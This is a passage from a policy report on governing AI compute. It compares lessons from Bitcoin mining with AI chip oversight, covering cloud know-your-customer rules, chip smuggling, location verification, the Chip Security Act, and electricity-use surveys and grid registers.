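Switching compute providers is much harder for an AI developer than leaving a mining pool was for BitFury. Large rental contracts run for years. Meta's 2025 agreements included $14.2 billion with the cloud company CoreWeave through 2031, $10 billion with Google over six years and $3 billion with Nebius over five. Anthropic probably got more than half of its computing capacity, measured by power, from Amazon's Trainium2 chips, so moving to Nvidia hardware would have meant adapting its software as well as finding data center space.

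Few suppliers could take on a customer of Anthropic's size at short notice. Anthropic used about 1.19 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, while CoreWeave, the largest specialist AI cloud company, had about 852,000 in total by Epoch AI's estimate. Supply was also tight in the first months of 2026, when hourly chip rental prices rose about 30%, according to Epoch AI.

Developers can still add suppliers quickly. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent the whole of Colossus 1, a Memphis data centre with about 300,000 H100-equivalents, from SpaceX, which also owns a competing developer. Large customers also have leverage. Two customers, almost certainly Microsoft and OpenAI, provided 65% of CoreWeave's revenue in the first quarter of 2026. But neither arrangement is like the rush out of GHash, in which thousands of miners acting separately could reduce a dominant pool's share within weeks. If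 one company came to control too much AI compute, regulators could not count on its customers to leave.

### Know-your-customer duties for cloud companies

Several proposals would require companies that rent out computing to check who their customers are, as banks must. This is the most direct way to find out who is using chips that someone else owns, because the cloud company has a contract with its tenant and can measure how many chips the tenant rents. Satellite images and sales figures don't show who the tenant is or how many chips it rents.

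The main American proposal is a draft rule, published by the Commerce Department on 29 January 2024, that would make US cloud providers and their foreign resellers verify the identity of foreign customers. Providers would also have to report foreigners who trained large AI models with potential for malicious cyber activity, according to a summary by the law firm Baker Botts. *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* (2024), an entry in the policy database AGORA, lists the rule as not enacted, though its copy of the text dates from March 2025.

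Export controls address part of the same problem. According to the law firm Greenberg Traurig, guidance of 31 May 2026 confirmed that companies headquartered in China need a licence to receive advanced American chips anywhere in the world. A January 2026 rule in the Federal Register also requires the final recipient to check its customers as a condition of certain chip sales to China.

Renting chips is less restricted than buying them. As of early 2026, Chinese companies could legally rent American chips in data centres outside China, according to Epoch AI. Under May 2025 guidance described by Kharon, a provider may need a licence if it knows that the work is linked to military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction. But providers have no general duty to identify their customers, so they may not know enough for the licence requirement to apply.

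The 2024 proposal would help with this problem but do little about domestic concentration. OpenAI and Anthropic are American companies, so a rule about foreign customers would not cover them. Extending the rule to domestic customers would still miss developers that use their own company's chips. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI accounted for about half of the 6.1 million H100-equivalents in the table above, and almost none of that passed through an outside cloud company. OpenAI and Anthropic are already known to be cloud customers, so the useful information would be how much compute they use, which outsiders can currently estimate only to within a factor of about two.

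Proxy pools suggest two further requirements, although this is an inference from mining and not a finding about cloud companies. Resellers would have to pass on the identity of the final user, and providers would have to look for common ownership behind separate accounts. A customer's name on an account can be as uninformative as a pool's tag on a block. For example, Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* points out that Microsoft rents chips from smaller cloud companies and then rents some of them to its own customers. A check by one of the smaller companies would identify only Microsoft.

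A developer could also split its work among several cloud companies, each of which would see only a moderate-sized customer. A regulator could add up the developer's total use only if all the companies reported to the same place and identified customers in the same way. It would also need independent technical evidence to check their reports. b10c could gather such evidence about mining because pools send their instructions to anyone who connects. Cloud companies do not publish anything similar about their customers' work.

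## Hardware makers as a point of control

Cloud companies can only report on customers they know about. A government could instead start with the manufacturers, because very few companies make mining machines or AI chips. In Cambridge's 2025 survey, Bitmain had 82% of the mining hardware market, and Bitmain, MicroBT and Canaan together had more than 99%. Those shares imply an HHI of about 6,900 to 7,000, compared with roughly 2,000 for mining pools when AntPool's group is counted as one pool. Most of the surveyed hashrate was in North America, so worldwide shares may differ somewhat. The three makers design their own chips but buy them from a few foundries, mainly TSMC and Samsung.

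Governments have made little use of mining hardware makers as a point of control. But several episodes since 2017 show what a maker can do to machines it has already sold, and how much it knows about where they go.

### The shutdown code in Bitmain's machines

In April 2017 an anonymous researcher revealed that Bitmain could remotely switch off most of its Antminer machines. Each machine sent its serial number to a Bitmain server every one to eleven minutes, according to International Business Times UK, and a certain reply would have stopped it mining. Bitcoin Magazine's *Bitmain Can Remotely Shut Down Your Antminer (and Everyone Else’s)* estimated that abuse of the code, nicknamed Antbleed, could take about half of Bitcoin's hashrate offline. Brave New Coin's *Antbleed exposes 70 percent of Bitcoin miners to attack* gave a higher figure. The machines did not authenticate the server, so anyone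 who could impersonate it could also shut them down.

In its reply, Bitmain said it had wanted to let owners shut down stolen machines. A hosting company in Shenyang had withheld about 1,000 Antminers from their owner in 2014, and another in Georgia about 2,000 in 2015. Bitmain never finished the feature. It closed the test server in December 2016 but left the code in the machines. The company apologised and conceded that outsiders could have exploited the flaw. It released new firmware (the basic software that runs a machine), which owners had to install on each machine. Nobody is known to have used the code to attack miners.

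Supporters of controls on AI chips similarly want to stop hardware from working for unauthorized users. Bitmain's unfinished version of such a feature would have let strangers disable the hardware.

Many miners no longer depend on the manufacturer's firmware. In the Cambridge survey, only 44.4% of firmware came from manufacturers, while 26.4% was Vnish, a third-party product, and 17.6% was the miners' own. Nvidia's data-centre chips accept only firmware that Nvidia has signed, which gives the company firmer control over its hardware than Bitmain has.

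### Nvidia's mining limit and its sales figures

Miners of Ethereum, then the second-largest cryptocurrency, used graphics cards until the network stopped using proof of work in September 2022. They bought so many that gamers struggled to find any. In February 2021 Nvidia announced that a new gaming card, the RTX 3060, would detect Ethereum mining and roughly halve its speed. Nvidia extended the limit to other cards in May.

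The limit on the first card failed within a month. By August miners were getting about 70% of full speed from the later cards, and by May 2022 practically all of it. Nvidia had designed the chips and written their software, but the cards' owners could earn more by defeating the limit. The limit also made Nvidia a target for hackers, who stole internal data from the company in February 2022 and demanded that it remove the limit.

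The closest AI counterpart would be a chip designed not to work in a large training run. Its designers would face fewer opponents than Nvidia did, and a well-known cloud company would risk more than an anonymous miner by tampering with its hardware. That risk would not deter a smuggler or a hostile government in the same way, and either could spend far more on tampering.

Nvidia's sales records were also an unreliable guide to how buyers used its chips. In May 2022 the company paid $5.5 million to settle charges from the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US markets regulator, without admitting or denying them. The regulator found that mining had contributed significantly to the growth in Nvidia's gaming revenue in two quarters of its 2018 financial year, and that Nvidia had not told investors. The omission was more misleading because Nvidia had discussed mining's effect on other parts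 of its business.

Shops sold those cards as gaming products, so the sales category was wrong even without falsified invoices. Sales figures for AI chips have the same weakness, because a chip that its maker records as sold to a cloud company in Malaysia may be used by someone else or somewhere else.

### How TSMC came to make chips for Huawei

The most serious failure happened at a foundry, TSMC. In October 2024 the research firm TechInsights took apart an Ascend 910B, then Huawei's leading AI processor, and found a piece of silicon that TSMC had made. American rules had barred TSMC from making such chips for Huawei since 2020. The silicon matched a design ordered by Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer with ties to Bitmain co-founder Micree Zhan. TSMC stopped supplying Sophgo, which denied any business relationship with Huawei. In January 2025 the US Commerce Department put Sophgo on its Entity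 List, which restricts a company's access to American technology.

Lennart Heim, then at RAND, estimated that TSMC had made almost three million pieces of silicon to this design. Huawei's newer 910C uses two of them. If all three million had ended up in working 910Cs, those chips would have roughly the computing power of a million H100s, based on the conversion rate implied by Cottier and Bye's estimate for the Horinger data centre. Some pieces were probably defective or went into older models, but this one customer still probably obtained more AI compute for Huawei than smugglers took into China in all of 2024.

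TSMC knew how many wafers it had made and who had paid for them, but apparently not who would receive the chips. The chips' size and design should have raised questions, since the customer was best known for its links to mining. The Commerce Department responded in January 2025 with a rule that requires foundries to presume an advanced chip is a restricted AI processor unless an approved designer or packaging company is involved or the foundry can show otherwise.

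### American suspicion of Bitmain

From late 2024, American customs officers held shipments of Bitmain's Antminers at the request of the Federal Communications Commission, which regulates radio equipment. Industry executives estimated that up to 10,000 machines were held. Officers began to release some in March 2025. Some miners suspected that the machines were held because of Sophgo, which supplied a chip for the control boards of certain models.

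People were already worried more broadly about Chinese equipment and the electricity grid. In *Move over, TikTok* (Schwartz, 2024), Anita Nikolich, a researcher at the blockchain intelligence firm Inca Digital, said that Chinese firms owned about a third of American mining infrastructure. The investor Nic Carter, responding to earlier press coverage, said it was more likely that rival data centres were spreading suspicion than that China was spying through mining chips. In May 2024 President Biden ordered a Chinese-owned company, MineOne, to sell a mining site within a mile of a nuclear missile base in Wyoming.

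In November 2025, Bloomberg reported that the Department of Homeland Security was leading an inquiry into whether Bitmain's machines could be used to spy or to sabotage the grid. Bitmain denied that it could control the machines from China.

By a rough calculation, a flaw like Antbleed could today shut off at most about 2.5 gigawatts of American mining at once, as much as two large nuclear reactors produce. Grid operators plan for the sudden loss of large loads, but a loss this large would be unusual, so officials might care. The Energy Department's estimate of 50 terawatt-hours a year means that American mining draws an average of 5.7 gigawatts, and machines with manufacturers' firmware draw about 2.5 gigawatts if they make up 44.4% of that. This upper limit assumes that every maker's firmware has the same flaw, and no public evidence shows that any does.

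### Why AI chips differ from mining machines

| | Bitcoin mining machine | AI chip |
|---|---|---|
| Price | About $6,300 in Cambridge's estimate of the cost of a majority attack | $25,000–32,000 for a Hopper chip in 2024 |
| Buyers | Mining companies and many individuals | Five companies hold 71% of the compute Epoch AI tracks |
| Smallest useful number | One | A few dozen to run a large model, thousands to train one |
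| Other uses | None | Most kinds of heavy computing |
| Governments at the destination | Some welcome mining, others ban it | Most want more chips |

The differences in the first three rows make AI chips easier to track. A $50 inspection would add almost 1% to the price of a mining machine but at most 0.2% to the price of an AI chip. A registry would also need to cover fewer owners, and most of the compute would belong to large companies that have little reason to smuggle chips.

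The properties in the last two rows make AI chips harder to track. A used H100 is valuable to any company that trains or runs models, so it has a wide resale market. Chips also pass through server makers, distributors and cloud companies before anyone switches them on. Once they reach China, American inspectors cannot follow them, and the Chinese government has little reason to help. Smuggled chips can go into an existing data centre next to legally imported ones, so the need for large sites does not solve this problem.

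### How many chips are smuggled

The best-known estimate comes from a 2025 study by Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist for the Center for a New American Security, a think tank. It put the number of AI chips smuggled into China in 2024 at between 10,000 and several hundred thousand, with a central estimate of 140,000. The central figure would be about 4% of the Hopper chips that de Vries-Gao estimated Nvidia made that year. The range is far wider than Epoch AI's interval for Horinger because smugglers leave only indirect evidence, such as court cases, resale adverts and press reports.

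Prosecutions give a partial check on the 2024 range. In November 2026 the Justice and Commerce departments said that prosecutors had charged 17 people in six separate investigations under the Trump administration, over semiconductors worth billions of dollars, according to Evertiq's *US confirms criminal export control investigation into Megaspeed* (2026). At 2024 prices, $2 billion would buy about 60,000 to 80,000 Hopper chips, or fewer if the sum includes complete servers. The charges are allegations and cover only the cases investigators found, but they make the bottom of the range look too low.

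The largest open case concerns Megaspeed, a data-centre company in Singapore that the Commerce Department began investigating in 2024. In May 2025 the department asked Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales, and in June Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list. Singapore's police and customs had meanwhile been examining whether servers that went through Singapore to Malaysia had then gone elsewhere. The Justice Department now leads a criminal investigation. Megaspeed says it takes its export obligations seriously and has hired a law firm to inventory all its chips.

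According to Evertiq, press reports put Megaspeed's purchases of Nvidia chips at more than $4.8 billion over two years. If the chips were all Hoppers, that would be roughly 150,000 to 190,000 of them, more than Grunewald and Fist's central estimate for all smuggling in 2024. Nobody has shown how many, if any, reached China. But the purchases are large enough that a single finding about them could considerably change estimates of smuggling.

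Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in 2025 that there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion". When two congressional committees questioned him on 1 December 2026, he no longer denied that smuggling had occurred and called it a "complex problem". He could not recall how many chips Nvidia had sold to Megaspeed or what checks Nvidia had made, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Top Five Takeaways From Jensen Huang's Transcribed Interview* (2026). The committee's Republican majority wrote that account and is openly critical of Huang. Huang said the general counsel, Tim Teter, was responsible for checking customers. Investigators still had to ask Nvidia for its sales records because the government had no list of its own.

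### Registries and inspections

In a chip registry, the maker would record each chip's serial number and first buyer, and later owners would report every sale or move. In 2025 the Commerce Department had no information about where exported chips were, according to TechSpot. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes the bureau that enforces export controls as so short of resources that stopping smuggling had proved almost impossible.

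With a registry, a small number of inspectors could check a large stock of chips by random sampling, as in Shavit's plan for checking training runs. If 1% of a customer's 100,000 declared chips were missing, an inspector who asked to see 459 chosen at random would have a 99% chance of picking at least one of the missing chips.

The calculation assumes that the inspector sees the real chips. Federal prosecutors in New York alleged in a March 2026 case that the defendants set out dummy servers for auditors after the real ones had gone to China. An inspector would therefore have to verify a chip's identity electronically, and should arrive with little warning.

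### Locating a chip by the speed of its replies

Location verification would replace some of these visits. A trusted server sends a message to a chip, the chip signs a reply with its secret key, and the server measures how long the exchange takes. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so each millisecond of a round trip allows for at most 100 kilometres of distance:

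maximum distance in km ≈ round-trip time in milliseconds × 100

If a server in Singapore receives a reply within 5 milliseconds, the chip is no more than about 500 kilometres away. Shanghai is about 3,800 kilometres away, so a reply from there would take at least 38 milliseconds. An owner can make the chip seem further away by delaying the reply, but cannot make the signal travel faster.

The method is much better at ruling out countries than at finding a chip's exact address. The same 5 milliseconds from a server in Hanoi would not rule out Nanning, a Chinese city about 330 kilometres away. Real connections are also slower and less direct than this calculation assumes, so a verifier would need servers fairly close to the chips. According to TechSpot, Fist, a former engineer, told reporters that the method would work at the country level.

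Much of the necessary technology exists. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia GPU tracking tech proposed by US lawmakers in smuggling crackdown*, two sources said that Alphabet, Google's parent company, uses something similar to track its own AI chips. Dorsey's *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* (2026), a Heritage Foundation commentary that favours the idea, points to demonstrations on Nvidia's H100. In December 2025 Nvidia announced Fleet Intelligence, software that lets customers monitor their chips across data centres. According to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), the software could indicate which country a chip is in, but Nvidia would not say whether it could prevent smuggling.

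These systems work for owners who want to know where their chips are, but a smuggler can keep the chips off the internet. Someone who extracts a chip's key could also have a computer in the approved country answer in the chip's place. The timing is therefore trustworthy only if the key stays secret, and researchers with physical access to a server have already extracted the keys behind Nvidia's attestation.

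### The Chip Security Act

Eight members of Congress from both parties introduced the Chip Security Act in the House on 15 May 2025, according to Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025). Before exporting a chip, makers would have to include technology that verifies its location. The bill's supporters present it partly as a way to sell more chips safely. Huizenga's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–8* contains a version that opens by calling for American technology to be the foundation of AI worldwide and for allies to have access to advanced computing.

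The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a looser version of the Chip Security Act in March 2026. The Commerce Department would choose whether to require software, firmware, hardware or physical measures such as periodic audits at the approved site, and would have up to a year after the bill became law to impose the requirement. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that "periodic" inspections need not be random, so a company could move chips before the auditors arrived, and that a year is too long. Rehman claims no legal expertise, but the first objection fits the allegations about dummy servers. The second is reasonable because the stock of chips without any such mechanism grows while the rules are being written.

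In the same month, the Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a congressman and former physicist who co-sponsored the bill, later said that Nvidia's representatives had privately told him in technical discussions, "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not confirm the account. Six companies that track sensitive shipments have also backed the bill, according to Slashdot's *US Bill Would Mandate AI Chip Location Tracking to Thwart China*, though they may hope to sell their services under it.

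As of early December 2026, the Act was close to becoming law. It is one of three chip bills that congressional leaders have agreed to attach to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last necessary approval on 3 December, as Faisal reported in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026). Another of the three, the AI Overwatch Act, would bar sales of chips as powerful as Nvidia's Blackwells to China for at least 18 months. The United States still allows sales of the older H200 to China case by case, so the same Chinese city can contain both legal and smuggled H200s, and only a registry or a licence record would distinguish them.

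### When a control becomes a vulnerability

Chipmakers and many security researchers object most strongly to controls that can stop a chip from working. In August 2025 David Reber, Nvidia's chief security officer, wrote that Nvidia's chips do not and should not have kill switches, because hackers and hostile governments would try to use them. Reber compared kill switches to the Clipper chip, a 1990s encryption device that gave the US government a way to read messages. In 1994 the researcher Matt Blaze found a flaw in the Clipper design that let users keep the encryption while disabling the government's access.

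Nvidia has a commercial interest in this argument, but Antbleed supports it. A small piece of unfinished code, written for a defensible purpose, put at least half of a worldwide network at risk. A similar flaw in AI chips could interrupt hospitals, banks and government offices at the same time.

Foreign buyers may also distrust the hardware. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over supposed backdoors in the H20, a chip made for the Chinese market, and Nvidia denied there were any. American officials had much the same fear about Bitmain. If customers believe the US government can locate or disable their chips, some will prefer Huawei's.

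A location check carries less risk than a shutdown control because a chip can report its location without having a remote off switch. Attackers who broke into a location-check system might learn where the world's AI chips are, which would be valuable to thieves and foreign militaries, but the chips would keep working. Foster's original plan, as Reuters described it in 2025, included both tracking chips and preventing unlicensed ones from starting up, whereas the options in the Chip Security Act concern location.

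A chip that stops responding may be in China, but it may also be broken, in storage or behind a strict firewall, which makes it difficult to decide what to do. If there are no consequences, a smuggler can avoid detection by disconnecting the chip. If the chip shuts itself down, smuggling becomes much less profitable, but a fault in the licensing system could also disable honest customers' hardware. A compromise is to investigate the customer and refuse further sales until it accounts for the missing chips. This adds no shutdown control to the chip, and the loss of future sales is a serious penalty for a company that needs each new generation of hardware.

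Nvidia's refusal to sell to Megaspeed was a penalty of this kind, but it came a year after the Commerce Department opened its investigation. Regular location checks might have shortened that delay. They would not have helped with Sophgo, which ordered chips that were not supposed to be AI processors. TSMC accepted the orders because it did not connect them with Huawei.

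## Surveys and registers of large electricity users

A large computing site needs electricity no matter who made or sold its chips. A government can therefore ask the site's operator or its utility how much electricity it uses. Cambridge's survey of miners was voluntary, so it left out any company that chose not to answer. In early 2024 the US government tried to require answers from miners, but gave up 37 days later.

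### The emergency survey of miners

In January 2024 the Energy Information Administration (EIA), the statistical agency of the US Department of Energy, estimated that cryptocurrency mining used between 0.6% and 2.3% of the country's electricity. EIA wanted to replace this wide range with data from mining companies.

Under the Paperwork Reduction Act, a US federal agency that wants to put the same questions to ten or more people or companies must normally publish a proposal, allow 60 days for comments and then seek approval from the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB). The agency can skip the wait if it is reasonably likely to harm the public. EIA's administrator, Joseph DeCarolis, asked for emergency approval on 24 January, and OMB gave it within days, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie.

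EIA sent its new form, EIA-862, to 82 mining companies. The first answers were due on 23 February, and further answers on the last Friday of every month. *Texas Bitcoin miner sues feds over energy survey* (Rowe, 2024) reported that companies that did not respond faced possible civil penalties or criminal prosecution. On 9 February EIA also proposed running the survey for three years under the ordinary approval procedure, so the emergency approval mattered mainly for the months before that procedure could finish.

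DeCarolis argued that the rising price of Bitcoin would attract more mining while a cold snap was already raising electricity demand. "Public harm is reasonably likely if normal clearance procedures are followed," he wrote, as quoted in Fortune's *Department of Energy drops emergency survey of Bitcoin miners after legal backlash*. Supporters of the survey also pointed to the cost to other customers. The consultancy Wood Mackenzie had estimated that mining raised other Texans' electricity costs by $1.8 billion a year, or 4.7%.

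Riot Platforms, a listed mining company, and the Texas Blockchain Council, an industry association, sued in federal court in Texas on 22 February. They answered that miners are among the first customers to switch off during a cold snap. They also argued that EIA had not shown how a faster survey would prevent any harm, that the short deadline made it too costly to comply, and that the questions covered confidential information. Their lawyer, Kara Rollins, suspected a political motive. Democrats in Congress had been pressing for compulsory disclosure since July 2022.

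Judge Alan Albright granted a temporary restraining order the next day, hours before the first deadline. The order barred the government from requiring the plaintiffs or their members to respond and from collecting the survey data, and required it to sequester any answers it already had. Three days later OMB withdrew its approval. In a settlement on 1 March, EIA agreed to destroy all the data it had received or received later, and to go through public notice and comment before seeking similar data again.

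### Whether the agency could ask at all

EIA's case for an emergency was weak. Members of Congress had been asking for this information for a year and a half, so the growth of mining was not a surprise, and answers due in late February could do little about a cold snap in January. Michael Gerrard, a professor of energy regulation at Columbia University, gave Rowe a better reason for speed. Companies will want to keep their mines running once they have built them, so a government considering controls has to act before they build many more. This explains why EIA hurried, but it does not show that a delay of some months would have caused public harm.

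The lawsuit did not settle whether EIA could require miners to report. EIA's power to require reports dates from the oil embargo of 1973, when the government depended on voluntary figures from energy companies and could not tell how serious the shortage was. Maksimov (2026), in *Information Is Power*, a report for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, recounts that senators heard testimony about a "crisis of confidence" in the figures. A 1974 law requires anyone engaged in "major energy consumption" to give the administrator the information he or she prescribes.

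Rollins said that Riot would welcome a survey that went through the normal procedure. Thomas Cmar of Earthjustice, an environmental law group on the opposing side, said that EIA clearly had the authority to collect the data. The two sides therefore disagreed mainly about the procedure EIA had used. But no court has decided how much electricity a miner must use to count as a "major" consumer, or which commercial details EIA may demand besides electricity use.

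The procedural mistake caused a long delay. Rollins expected the ordinary route to take a year or more, and more than two years later the government was still relying on estimates of how much electricity miners used. EIA has since used emergency approval for a less contentious subject, an inventory of generators' air permits. It obtained the approval in February 2026 and proposed in March to extend the collection for three years, according to Learn Laws' *EIA Seeks Extension for State-Level Generator Air Permit Inventory* (2026). EIA mainly wants to fill a gap in its data on backup generators, which analysts already use to estimate the size of data centres. Air permits are government records, so companies have less reason to object.

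### From miners to data centres

EIA began its work on data centres with voluntary pilot studies in Texas, in Washington state, and in Northern Virginia and Washington, DC, which it announced on 25 March 2026 (EIA, 2026). It had identified 196 companies with data centres in those places and would ask each about at least one, so a company with many sites could take part by describing only one of them. The studies covered energy sources, electricity use, site characteristics, servers and cooling.

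Little of this information is public. Maksimov cites a 2024 review of thirteen large operators of AI data centres, in which only Meta and Apple regularly reported their data centres' electricity use separately from that of the rest of the company. A total for Amazon, for example, could include its warehouses and grocery stores.

On the day EIA announced the pilots, Senators Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, urged it to make annual reporting compulsory and publish the results. They asked for data on hourly, annual and peak consumption, the prices data centres pay, and the electricity use of AI servers compared with general cloud computing (U.S. Senate, 2026). Tristan Abbey, who now heads the agency, replied on 9 April that the pilots were a necessary step towards a compulsory national survey, which EIA planned to develop through notice and comment (EIA, 2026). EIA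 would first run a second round of pilots in at least three more states and finish both rounds by 30 September. The questions Abbey listed included annual consumption, on-site generation and PUE, but not hourly use or the split between AI and other work.

EIA published the proposal for the national survey, Form EIA-872, on 27 November 2026. The survey would cover every data centre designed for at least 1 megawatt of computing equipment. Voltgrid News' *EIA Proposes Data Center Energy Survey* (2026) reported that EIA expects about 1,400 respondents to file once a year and to spend 12,200 hours in total. That is 8.7 hours per respondent, or about $830 at EIA's hourly rate. The public can comment until 26 January 2027, and EIA plans to collect 2026 data in 2027.

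An annual form is less work for companies than the monthly one EIA sent to miners, but the answers will be out of date by the time anyone sees them. An annual figure would not show a change as rapid as the November 2026 rise in Epoch AI's estimate for Colossus 2.

EIA did not state in the notice whether companies would have to respond, according to Voltgrid News, and did not list the questions. The April letter suggests that EIA intends to make the survey compulsory, and the 1974 law would probably allow that, at least for large sites. OMB still has to approve the form.

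It is also unclear whether mines would have to file. According to a Taiwanese news report, 商傳媒's *美國擬普查資料中心用電 規模逾 1 百萬瓦設施全納管* (2026), the definition covers buildings, or separate parts of buildings, that house servers, storage and networking equipment, together with their power and cooling. A mining ASIC is computing equipment, but few people would call it a server. Official figures have so far counted mining and data centres separately. The Congressional Research Service's *Data Centers and Their Energy Consumption* (2026) gives an estimate of 176 terawatt-hours for American data centres in 2023, which excludes cryptocurrency. The Energy Department's figure of 50 terawatt-hours for mining in 2024 would add more than a quarter to that. If EIA keeps this division, a mine that converts to AI will look like new demand in the statistics, even if its electricity use has hardly changed.

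### What a national total would leave out

EIA would publish the results only in aggregate, under a 2018 law that protects confidential statistical data. The same law generally prevents an agency from using a company's answers for regulation or enforcement without the company's consent. An official could not use the forms to look up which companies control the largest sites.

The published total would measure energy use, not concentration. If data centres used 200 terawatt-hours in a year, the total would be the same whether one company used all of it (an HHI of 10,000) or ten companies used 20 terawatt-hours each (an HHI of 1,000). EIA could publish a more useful figure, the four largest companies' combined share of data-centre electricity, without naming them. The US Census Bureau already reports the combined share of the four largest companies in many industries.

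Even that would rank companies only by electricity use, and some chips provide much more computing per megawatt than others. The ranking would also depend on which company fills in the form. At the Stargate campus in Abilene, for example, the site's developer, the owner of the chips and their user are three different companies, and any of them could reasonably be listed as the one in charge.

Maksimov wants Congress to make AI data centres report training and inference (running finished models) separately, because the power swings of training can disturb the grid. The same figures would help anyone trying to monitor frontier AI development. But a company that rents out a building may not know what its tenants' chips are doing, and EIA could not easily check the answers of companies that do know.

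Even so, the survey would include the many sites below 100 megawatts that Epoch AI's satellite analysts are most likely to miss. It would also give researchers a national total that does not depend on chip sales to compare with their own estimates.

### Registers for the electricity grid

Grid operators have more urgent reasons to know about large computing sites. In one incident that Maksimov describes, a voltage fluctuation in Virginia caused 60 data centres to disconnect and switch to their own generators, and operators had to cut power production quickly to prevent wider outages. Demand has suddenly fallen by about 1,500 megawatts in this way on each of two American grids. On 4 May 2026 the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which sets reliability standards for the grid, issued its highest level of alert about computing sites, covering AI training, cryptocurrency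 mining and ordinary data centres.

Several registers and reporting schemes now exist or are on the way:

| Scheme | Threshold | Information | Who sees it | Main gaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texas mining register | Over 75 MW of demand | Location, owner, demand | State utility commission and grid operator | Smaller mines, all AI sites |
| PJM large-load register | 50 MW of peak demand | Location, service area, own power supply | PJM | Existing customers, chips, tenants |
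| NERC standards (proposed) | 50 MW, connected above 100 kilovolts | Technical data on how a site affects the grid | Grid operators and NERC | Smaller sites, chips, tenants |
| Form EIA-872 (proposed) | 1 MW of IT capacity | Energy use and site characteristics | EIA; the public sees totals | Shares of individual companies |
| EU data-centre reporting | 500 kW of IT power | Energy, water, waste heat, server capacity | Authorities; the public sees mainly totals | AI chips, tenants, defence sites |

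Texas shows that a government can make miners register if it takes the slower route of passing a law and then adopting a rule. The legislature passed a law specifically covering mines in 2023, and the state's utility commission adopted the detailed rule in November 2024, after EIA's survey had failed. Existing mines had until February 2025 to register, with fines of up to $25,000 a day for breaking the rule. Because the register depends on what the machines are for, a mine that replaces its ASICs with AI chips no longer fits the definition, although its effect on the grid may be just as large. A 2025 Texas law partly closes this gap by requiring information from new customers seeking to connect 75 megawatts or more.

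PJM, the largest American grid operator, serves 13 states and includes much of Virginia's data-centre industry. Its members voted for a voluntary register that would match large customers with new power plants. PJM's board rejected this as insufficient and in July 2026 proposed a register of all new customers with at least 50 megawatts of peak demand (Aton, 2026, *PJM proposes data center registry with teeth*). From June 2027, PJM could cut power to large customers without their own generation before resorting to emergency measures, and would pay them for the interruption. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission has since approved the 50-megawatt register, according to 商傳媒.

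Registration therefore has consequences, which gives companies a reason to avoid it. A developer could keep a site just below 50 megawatts or build its own power plant. PJM's register includes whether a customer has its own supply, so it would still record a site with its own plant unless that site had no grid connection.

When Maksimov wrote in June 2026, NERC's rules applied to utilities and power producers but not to their customers, so a data centre had no duty to follow even the "essential actions" in the May alert. NERC has since asked the federal commission to approve standards for computing sites. Compliance could give grid operators simulation models and real-time consumption data, which would reveal much more about a site's activity than an annual total. However, the standards are meant to keep the grid stable, and grid operators have no reason to find out which company is training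 a model.

The European Union has required data centres to report every year since 2024, two years before EIA committed to a compulsory survey, as devtake's *The US government is about to make data centers show their power* points out. The EU's threshold of 500 kilowatts is the lowest in the table. Operators also report a measure of server capacity, which brings the European scheme closer to measuring compute than the American ones. But they do not have to report how many AI chips they have or who rents them.

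At Abilene's ratio of computing to IT power, a site just below the European threshold could hold about 620 H100-equivalents, and one just below EIA's about 1,240. PJM's 50-megawatt threshold applies to total demand, so with a PUE of 1.2, a site just below it could hold about 52,000. Under the assumptions that Sastry and colleagues used for GPT-4, that many could complete a training run of 10^26 operations in about 75 days. A regulator who relied on PJM's threshold could therefore miss a frontier training run, though the threshold may suit a grid operator.

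A new federal law may add information from utilities about computing sites. Congress passed the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act on 1 December 2026, and President Trump signed it two days later, according to the White House's *President Trump Signs Landmark Permitting Reform to Cut Energy Bills* (2026). Most of the law concerns permits for energy projects. It also makes data centres pay for their own grid connections, according to ABC News' *How bipartisan permitting bill could reshape the energy landscape, including data centers* (2026). 商傳媒, citing the legal news site JD Supra, reports that EIA must change Form 861 to include computing sites. This secondhand report gives neither a threshold nor a starting date.

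If the report is right, the change could be useful because EIA would not need the cooperation of data-centre operators. Utilities already report their sales and prices each year on Form 861. They know how much electricity passes through each meter but not how much a customer generates on site, which EIA plans to ask operators about on a separate form. EIA would then have two separate measurements of the same industry and could look for errors where they differ widely.

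### Legal objections to reporting compute

The United States has already tried to register AI compute directly. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required companies to tell the Commerce Department the location and total computing power of any cluster capable of more than 10^20 operations per second, or about 100,000 H100s at peak 16-bit speed. Developers also had to report training runs above 10^26 operations. The cluster reports would have shown the government who held the largest clusters, which none of the electricity schemes is designed to do.

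The order relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the government survey industry for national defence. Opponents argued that the law was not meant for routine oversight of AI. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before the Commerce Department had finished its detailed rule. As with the mining survey, the reporting ended without a court deciding whether the government could demand the information. The executive branch could impose both requirements quickly and withdraw them easily. A reporting duty passed by Congress would take longer to create, but a new president could not cancel it alone.

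*Legal Challenges to Compute Governance* (Bernabei, Baker and Fabrizio, 2024) sets out objections that would apply even to a reporting duty with a sound legal basis. Companies will want to know who checks the information, how the government keeps it secure, and whether it exposes trade secrets or personal data. Bernabei and colleagues expect some resistance even if the information is not private. They cite the 2016 dispute in which the FBI wanted Apple to help it get into a suspected terrorist's iPhone. Apple challenged the demand, but the FBI paid someone else to break into the phone before the court heard the case, so the court did not resolve the legal question.

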